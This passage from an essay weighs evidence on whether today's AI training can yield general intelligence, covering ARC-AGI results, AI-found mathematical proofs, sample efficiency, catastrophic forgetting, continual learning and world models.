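Schema, a system built by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, tests Chollet's view more directly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes how it makes a language model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games, while the best models without such help scored less than 14%. The researchers used the stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better result, but that can't explain such a large gap. Schema didn't change the models' weights, so the procedure for finding a program made the difference, as Chollet would expect.

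Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar without Schema. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for how each game worked and its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This looks a lot like building a new program on the spot, within the model's own written reasoning.

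By Chollet's own argument, however, success at a fixed test is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it by training a model on enough similar tasks. Twenty-five of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and a developer could generate thousands like them for training. The number of actions a model takes measures how efficiently it learns a particular game, but not how much experience it needed beforehand. Still, Chollet's textbook describes a failure to adapt as inherent to curve fitting, and a model that works out the rules of an unseen game in fewer moves than most people does adapt, at least in games like these.

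### Language models, program search and small networks

Competitors have tried very different methods on the same puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program search with no neural network. It costs $0.000035 per puzzle and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

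Other researchers trained small recursive networks, which revise an answer by running it through the same layers many times. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights in two parts, one of which updates more slowly. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. TRM's designer, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first prize for best paper in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Both models learned from a small collection of puzzles, altered copies of those puzzles, and the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the test answers.

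The recursion may matter less than it first seemed. When the ARC Prize team analyzed HRM in 2025, an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in its place, and most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde then matched both networks with a small ordinary transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

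*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses a much larger language model, with 176 billion weights. Several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | General language model | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Frieder's agents | Language model that writes and tests programs | – | 87.2% |
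| AlexNot | Program search without a neural network | – | 13.3% |
| TRM | Recursive network, 7 million weights | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | Recursive network, 27 million weights | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Vakde's network | Small ordinary transformer | 44% | 7% |

The systems did not all face the same set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. The large differences suggest that broad pretraining helps more than either program search or recursion alone. In Chollet's terms the comparison is unfair, because the language models had vastly more experience. Small networks are also improving. Faisal mentions one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

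Frieder's system is close to what Chollet recommended, since a trained network proposes programs and a computer runs them. The same agents scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. They tested their guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The network's weights did not change during the games. People wrote the software that organises this work, but a network trained by gradient descent comes up with the guesses and the programs.

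### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that even models with long chains of thought break down on large enough versions of simple puzzles. The researchers chose four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten disks take 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

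The researchers compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought. On the smallest puzzles it made no difference or lowered accuracy, and on medium ones it helped. On large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude could solve the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that its training data contained few examples of that puzzle, which would support Chollet's view that familiarity matters more than difficulty.

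In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the test's river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, and the researchers had counted these cases as failures. He also argued that the models were reaching their output limits. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves, the models he tried could write one.

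The objection that some puzzles were impossible settles those cases, but the objection about output space explains only some of the other failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 15 disks needs about 330,000, far over the limit. The solution for eight disks needs only about 2,500, and accuracy was already falling steeply there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests and reached a similar conclusion. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the test included only solvable versions.

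Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Such a model has learned the procedure but can't carry it out reliably. This doesn't explain the shrinking chains of thought, which remain the most interesting of Apple's findings.

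Later work dealt with the reliability problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It asked a language model for one move at a time, collected several answers for each move, and chose among them by vote. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result shows that a model can execute a very long procedure but doesn't show that it can discover one. The autumn 2026 proofs are a harder test of both abilities.

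### Problems that nobody had solved

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work if all of them ran throughout.

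The credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had begun. That is still difficult, but it is weaker evidence that the agents can find a new approach.

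On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable in a pair determines the other. It states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. It follows that for many practical problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is just as hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

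Another of these results concerns colouring the plane. The task is to colour every point so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Two colours are too few, because the three corners of a triangle with sides of length one all need different colours. Mathematicians had long known that seven colours are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are too few, using an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs at least five. The natural next step was to look for a larger arrangement that needs at least six.

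The computer scientist Bill Gasarch assumed that OpenAI had done this when he heard that it had ruled out five colours. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) explains that the proof works quite differently. It first shows that if any five-colouring exists, a "weakly measurable" one must exist too. Roughly, this means that its coloured regions are well-behaved enough for measure theory, the mathematics of area and volume. The proof then shows that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but had not used them to prove something about all colourings. Gasarch calls it a clear case in which searching had "reached its limits" and OpenAI found a new approach.

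On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

A few days later OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and for the school method that power is 3. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the answer was 2. Millidge's perfect model of today's internet would presumably have predicted 2, and it would not have produced a proof of a different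 answer.

### What to credit to gradient descent

Each of these results came from a trained model used with some combination of other agents, a proof checker and human guidance, rather than from one forward pass of a network alone.

Gradient descent set the model's weights, and the model is the only part that proposes mathematical ideas on its own. Lean had existed for over a decade, and engineers could have set up thousands of cooperating programs long ago, but neither would have produced these proofs without a model that could suggest steps worth checking.

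Adding agents mostly means running more copies of the same model, which widens the search. People may also have written the software that divides up the work. If that software contains a method for attacking problems, it adds something beyond the model, but if it only passes messages and starts new copies, it is closer to extra computing time. Outsiders often cannot tell which it does. For example, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used its own research software and an internal Claude model to prove another open conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson (2026), one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he does not know how much the software contributed.

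A proof checker is an added ingredient if the model uses it while searching, because it can reject mistakes that the model would have built on. It also contains exact, hand-written rules of the sort that advocates of neurosymbolic AI recommend. A checker that only certifies a finished proof contributes little to finding it. OpenAI has not said which role the proof checker Lean played in its October results. By the second week of October, some of them had no Lean version yet, including a proof that no single method can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This suggests that the model did not always need to complete a formal proof to find an argument, although Lean may have been part of its training.

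Human guidance clearly counts as an added ingredient, and the amount varied a great deal between results. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. He argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed to guide it. He seems right about this proof, although Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The October results involved much less guidance, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI says its models worked on each for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The Riemann proof, though the most famous, is therefore not the best evidence of what a trained model can do by itself.

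Marcus had doubts about the October results too. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, its training or how often the model failed. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He is right that the failure rate matters. A model that solves one open problem in three would be a very different reasoner from one that solves one in ten thousand, even if the published successes were the same.

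The possibility that the models have no generality at all is harder to accept, because the results cover many areas of mathematics and computer science, and general models from the same months learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 without being told the rules. However, both kinds of task have clear success conditions, so Marcus's concern still applies to work that nobody can check automatically.

### Proofs and new concepts

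Some critics accept that the proofs are correct and that the model found much of them, but argue that proving a statement someone else has posed is different from forming the concepts that open up a new area of thought. The mathematician Terence Tao, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, have all raised versions of this objection. Zahavy's example, in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), is Einstein's general relativity. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Much follows from this idea by deduction, but deduction from the older physics would not have produced the idea itself.

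In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had set up the right preliminaries. Most of the achievement lay in choosing what to define, so a system that was given those definitions and found the proof would have done the easier part.

De Toffoli and Duede make a different complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof has to give people insight. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on whether a system can reason, since an argument can be valid and original before anyone else understands it.

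The cases are mixed evidence on the objection about concepts. In the plane-colouring proof, the model weakened an existing notion, measurable colouring, and used it in a way that nobody had before. The Unique Games proof went further if Moshkovitz is right that its construction is completely new, since the model then did more than rearrange known ones. In both cases, though, the model formed the idea to answer a question that people had already asked and had reasons to think worth asking. None of these proofs involved a model proposing a new field or a conjecture that others went on to study for decades.

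In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) reports that less than a week after the Riemann proof, a colleague said AI cannot be truly creative because no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. The colleague's standard is too strict as a test of general reasoning, since almost no human mathematician has posed such a question either, but it was fair to say that AI had not yet done so.

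Whether AI can produce new ideas depends heavily on what counts as one, as Gasarch's remarks show. A week after praising the new approach to colouring the plane, Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, joked that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, unlike most mathematicians. He later added, more seriously, that AI does combine known ideas and that current language models probably cannot come up with new ones. His praise and his doubt can both be right if a "new approach" is an unexpected use of existing concepts and a "new idea" is a concept with no close ancestor, a stricter standard that most human discoveries would also fail.

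According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team at Chollet's foundation announced the 2026 results in December and said that AI had shown it could work through open problems once someone had formalised them. The team's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. This gap is much narrower than the general inability to adapt that Chollet's textbook describes.

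Training may be slower at producing concepts than proofs, because reinforcement learning has no obvious reward for a good concept. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but it cannot simply mark a definition as correct. An indirect reward may be possible, because good concepts make other work shorter. If a definition takes ten lines and saves three lines in each of 50 proofs, it saves 140 lines overall, which a program can count. Whether such a reward would lead to deep concepts or only to handy abbreviations is an open question.

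## Learning from few examples and after training

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people need, but playing them did not change its weights, so a fresh copy would have to work out the rules again. The model had also needed far more data than any person sees to become that good at learning new games. Some researchers take these two facts as signs that today's training lacks something general intelligence requires.

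### An employee and a model with notes

Suppose an accounts office hires a new employee and gives a language model the same work. On the first day, the manager tells both that invoices above $10,000 need a second signature. The employee remembers the rule permanently, but the model follows it only until the conversation ends, so someone has to save it in a file of notes that the model rereads every morning.

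Three terms help to describe the difference:

- Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If the employee can process an unusual refund after two examples and the model needs six, the employee is three times as sample-efficient at that task.
- In-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged, is what the model does each morning when it rereads its notes.
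- Continual learning means going on learning lastingly from new experience without losing old abilities. By the end of the month the employee works faster and has a sense of which suppliers overcharge, although nobody wrote that down.

Learning from few examples and retaining what was learned are separate abilities. A model might learn a task from one example and retain nothing afterward. A network that its developers retrain every night might retain what it learns but need thousands of examples. Office work often requires both abilities. Baseten (2026), a company that trains and runs AI models, points out that an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

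### What a child hears and what a model reads

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that it is unclear whether sample efficiency has improved much at all. His essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to

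2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, roughly 170,000 times the child's total. Patel's own ratio of nearly a million to one is at the top of the range.

The estimate for the child is probably too high. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, reports that children master basic speech well before age four. But children and language models also learn different things from the words they receive. An 18-year-old knows a language or two and some school subjects, whereas a language model can discuss contract law in dozens of languages.

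Patel's evidence about later skills avoids this problem. A programmer who knows several languages doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times.

Part of the waste comes from how little a model learns from each attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that learns its answer of 21 was wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the arithmetic or the order of operations. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the chain of thought. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the mark carries about 0.08 bits on average.

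One objection to Patel is that evolution did much of the learning before the child was born, a view close to Buckman's comparison of evolution with gradient descent. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain a pretrained brain, since the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found something more like good training settings and loss functions, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

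This reply seems right about what evolution stored, but evolution's share could still be important. For example, a convolutional network's design takes a few lines of code and greatly reduces the number of training images the network needs. If the human advantage comes from something that fits in a genome, it may also be short enough for engineers to find, and it could be a better loss for gradient descent to minimise.

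Another objection is that larger models learn more from each example, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has weights. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide a computing budget between N and D to minimize loss, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. If the third term is 0.10, for example, the second is 0.082. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the third could rise to 0.182 without increasing the total loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. That is far less than 170,000, so according to this formula, a larger model alone cannot close the gap. But the formula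 describes one family of networks trained in one way, and a different design or loss could follow another curve.

Patel also considers the objection that children take in far more than words, a point LeCun emphasizes about vision. Counting sensory input would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born deaf or blind miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, so most of it can't be essential.

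In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, accepts the size of the gap but says it measures "the wrong loop". A commenter in the forum thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) makes a similar point, arguing that an adult learning something new should be compared with in-context learning, which can work from a few examples or even one, and can teach a model a new programming language. This is a good answer for tasks that fit in a prompt, but it leaves open how a model could build up years of experience.

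### Why new learning damages old abilities

When a model is trained further to make it remember something new, gradient descent tends to damage what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a network with only two weights.

Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In its old task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and training has set both weights to 1. In a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged because its input is zero. The network now gets the new task right, but its output for the old input is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but gradient descent doesn't find them because the old example is no longer part of the loss.

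Mixing old examples into the new training would solve this small problem, and developers do the same with language models. But a language model has learned from trillions of tokens, and developers can't retrain it on all of them for every new fact. They can take smaller training steps to protect the old abilities, but then the model learns new ones more slowly.

In networks made of many parts, further training can also disrupt communication between the parts. Baseten describes one module that signals danger with pattern X and another that has learned what X means. If training changes the first module's signal to Y, the second still responds only to X. Stored memories can fail in the same way, because they depend on internal representations that later learning changes.

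The brain seems to reduce such damage by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the publication Transformer, says that language models lack an equivalent of the hippocampus. It also gives a reason for freezing the weights. If a model learned from every user's feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

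Thinking Machines measured forgetting in 2025 by training a model with 8 billion weights on its company documents. Beforehand, the model answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly and scored 85% on an instruction-following test. Training only on the documents raised the document score to 43% but lowered the instruction-following score to 45%. When ordinary conversation made up 30% of the training data, the scores were 36% and 79%.

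The researchers then repaired the second model using on-policy distillation. In this method, the model writes answers to ordinary requests, a teacher model scores each token, and training makes the model more likely to produce tokens that the teacher scores highly. The teacher here was the original model, before it was trained on the documents. The scores rose to 41% and 83%, so the model recovered most of its old ability and kept its new knowledge.

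It is less clear that such repairs would keep working. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) spoke with O'Neill, Beren Millidge (chief technology officer of Zyphra) and John Schulman (an OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist at Thinking Machines). 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") that O'Neill said supervised training and on-policy distillation both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it protects general abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

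*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* suggests that supervised training is worse because it pushes the model to match every token of the examples, including details of style that have nothing to do with the task. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already writes and strengthens whatever scores well.

Millidge told Patel that developers keep training new base models because a model's progress from any one starting point eventually levels off. All three expected new versions to arrive more often, going from every three months to every week, every day and finally every hour. At that rate the distinction between retraining and continual learning would matter much less, at least for knowledge that everyone needs.

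Catastrophic forgetting also appears to be less severe than its name suggests. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, larger and pretrained models forget less. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less. In the two-weight example, the old task would have been unharmed if it had used only w₂. According to the same essay, "forgotten" knowledge often remains in the network, where researchers can detect and recover it fairly easily. This doesn't help a user who needs the right answer today, but it makes a solution seem more plausible.

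### In-context learning as a learned algorithm

In-context learning avoids forgetting because it does not change the model's weights. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn in context by performing gradient descent within its forward pass.

Suppose a prompt contains two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output for 3. A learner that assumes the rule is y = w × x could start at w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. This gives

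w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

so its prediction for 3 is 3. A simplified attention layer can get the same number without calculating w. It multiplies each example's input by the new input to measure how well they match, uses the result to weight that example's output, and adds everything up:

0.1 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 3

A second layer can do the same with the remaining errors, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and a third brings it to 5.25, closer to the correct answer of 6.

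Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on many random problems of this type. A single trained layer made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and deeper networks learned a faster variant. Training by gradient descent had produced an inner learner without anyone building a learning method into the weights, and it worked on new problems with the weights frozen. The network that Lake and Baroni trained to pick up invented words from 14 examples is another such inner learner.

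Large language models are a less clear case. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones often barely lowered accuracy. The examples seemed mainly to show the model which familiar task to do. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were labeled negative. The larger models tended to follow the reversed labels, which they could only have learned from the prompt.

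Also in 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a language model with 7 billion weights. The order of the examples affected the two differently, and they often gave different results. In 2025 Benoit Dherin and colleagues proved that a prompt affects a transformer block in the same way as a small temporary change to the block's weights. This equivalence follows from the mathematics of the block and doesn't show that the change is the one a good learning algorithm would make. Large models therefore learn from their prompts, but plain gradient descent is probably not a good description of how they do it.

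However it works, learning within a session is temporary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a language model to someone with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. Dwarkesh Patel gave an example in 2025 of a model helping him write an essay. Its suggestions are poor for the first four paragraphs and become useful once it has seen his rewrites, but it loses its sense of his style when the session ends. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel was not using the tools well, since he could have put much more work into them.

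*Prosaic Continual Learning* generalises the reply, arguing that good notes and a long context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. They probably can for the rule about signatures. But if the accounts model adds 2,000 words of notes a day, after a year of 250 working days it will have half a million words to reread or search. The notes also contain only what someone thought to write down. A written guide to the saxophone doesn't replace practice, and a sense of which invoices look wrong may be similarly hard to put into words.

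### Changing the weights during use

Several research groups have tried to update a model's weights with what it learns during use. In the simplest version, the update is temporary. The ARC Prize winner NVARC, for example, trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. This improves sample efficiency, but it isn't continual learning if the system starts afresh with the next puzzle.

TTT-E2E (2025) does something similar with long texts. The model keeps training on the text as it reads, so its weights hold a compressed version of the earlier parts. A version with 3 billion weights benefited from longer texts about as much as an ordinary transformer did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than the transformer at finding one exact detail in a long text, presumably because compression had discarded that detail.

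SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2025, aims at lasting change. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to correct answers afterwards, when the passage is no longer in the prompt. In the test of learning from a single passage, the model's accuracy was:

- 32.7% before any training on the passage
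- 33.5% after training on the passage itself
- 46.3% after training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model
- 47.0% after training on its own notes

Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow when training has to compare thousands. The model also lost earlier passages as it learned new ones.

Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced this forgetting in 2025 by limiting which weights could change. Their network had a large bank of memory slots and used only a few for each token. When it learned a new fact, training changed only the slots that were unusually active for that fact compared with ordinary text. After it learned a set of new facts, its score on questions about older knowledge fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when all the weights were trained on the same facts, and by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Lin later co-founded Engram, which,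 according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, aims to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

Self-distillation uses in-context learning to produce training data. A copy of the model with a worked example in its prompt acts as teacher for a copy without one, and the second copy gradually learns to do without the example what the first does with it. *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better results on new tasks than supervised training, and no catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill's warning was about hundreds of updates, so the important test is whether these results hold after that many.

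Some companies already use a slower form of the same idea. O'Neill described how the coding company Cursor runs internal tests on a new version of its Composer model every five hours, releasing it if it has improved and discarding it otherwise. The tests catch forgetting only in the abilities they cover, but the process lets experience from users change the weights several times a day.

### Whether learning needs a new algorithm

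Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his former student, think that the whole practice of training first and using later is a mistake. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They call this the big world hypothesis.
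2. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, and it has to keep changing as the agent meets new situations.
3. Human text and synthetic data can't replace this, because neither comes from the agent's own experience.
4. So an intelligent agent must learn continually from what happens when it acts.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models cover about 25% of intelligence. He also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and expects the cure to come from the thinking that led to continual backpropagation. This method trains a network by ordinary gradient descent but regularly replaces a few of its least useful units with new random ones. In the main experiments, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2024, a standard network had to learn thousands of image-classification tasks in a row. In one setting, its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to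 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline.

That experiment measured loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things. Forgetting old things is a different failure, and replacing units could make it worse if the program misjudges which units matter. Sutton may be right that related ideas would prevent forgetting, but these results don't show it.

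The argument's second step is also open to challenge. An agent has to update what it knows, but it can store the update in notes, a database or the next version of the model, as well as in its weights during use. A shop assistant with a price list doesn't have to memorise every price change. Sutton and Javed's argument is stronger for skills that nobody can write down. Even there, they object to how developers organise training rather than to gradient descent, which continual backpropagation still uses.

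In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, likens the genome to the code that trains an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning, rather than evolution, to the training itself. On this view, a brain is still training in adulthood. Byrnes argues that a model can't become a continual learner by imitating people. Their writing shows what they knew when they wrote it, but someone who spends five years founding a new field ends up with a changed brain. A model with frozen weights would have to simulate all that change within its context.

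To compare data fairly, Byrnes also counts the 18 years of other experience a teenager has before learning to drive in about 30 hours. No known general algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of video games, books and films and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it instead of collecting vast amounts of driving data. One possible reply, which nobody has confirmed or refuted, is that a much larger version of existing methods could do it but wouldn't fit in a car's computer.

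The argument about imitation is weaker for models that have gone through reinforcement learning, since they learn from the results of their own attempts and their weights change throughout that training. In-context learning also shows that training can produce a model that learns, at least in a limited way, while its weights are frozen. Byrnes has said he doesn't believe developers can turn the later stages of training into real continual learning, but he treats that as separate from his argument about imitation.

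Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disagrees with people who are reassured by the need for a new method. According to readers on Astral Codex Ten, it argues that AI companies are content to scale up current methods while this works, but would all start looking for a new one if it stopped working. This argument is about how long an obstacle would last, so it can be right even if Byrnes is right that the obstacle exists.

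One reader suspected that economics holds back continual learning more than technology does. Developers release a new model every few months, and a company that had trained its own copy would have to start again with each release. Another reader pointed out that continual learning is of little use without sample efficiency. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of 5 to 10.

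Patel came to a view close to Alexander's during 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because he expected it to automate AI research. But he had not concluded that the gap in learning was closed. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He also reported a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026 in which better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did.

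O'Neill is less sure that automated research would find what is missing. He told Patel that the best learner a chip could run might be so different from today's models that researchers would have to abandon gradient descent and neural networks. He doubted that language models could discover such a learner, however many copies worked on the problem. Patel thought it would be strange for progress to stop just short of that point after everything deep learning had achieved since 2012.

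## Models of the physical world and planning

LeCun also thinks that language models lack something essential, but he would keep neural networks and gradient descent. He thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes him defining it as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, includes in her definition how objects look from new angles and how they respond to force. She calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI.

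A world model differs from a store of facts about the world. A store of facts may include "glasses break when they fall on a hard floor". Given a glass of water near the edge of a table and a push of a certain strength, a world model predicts whether the glass will slide a little, tip over or go off the edge. It can also compare several pushes that nobody has ever described. A cat uses some of this ability when it judges a jump, even though it can't state facts about jumping.

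LeCun's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Text contains too little of the physical world for a system to learn how that world works.
2. The rest has to come from continuous data such as video, and predicting every detail of such data is hopeless.
3. Planning requires predicting what different actions would lead to.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs a different design, which learns from sensory data, predicts only what matters and uses its predictions to choose actions.

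### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun supports the claim about text with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) ("Yann LeCun: training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence"). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available online, at about three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. This gives

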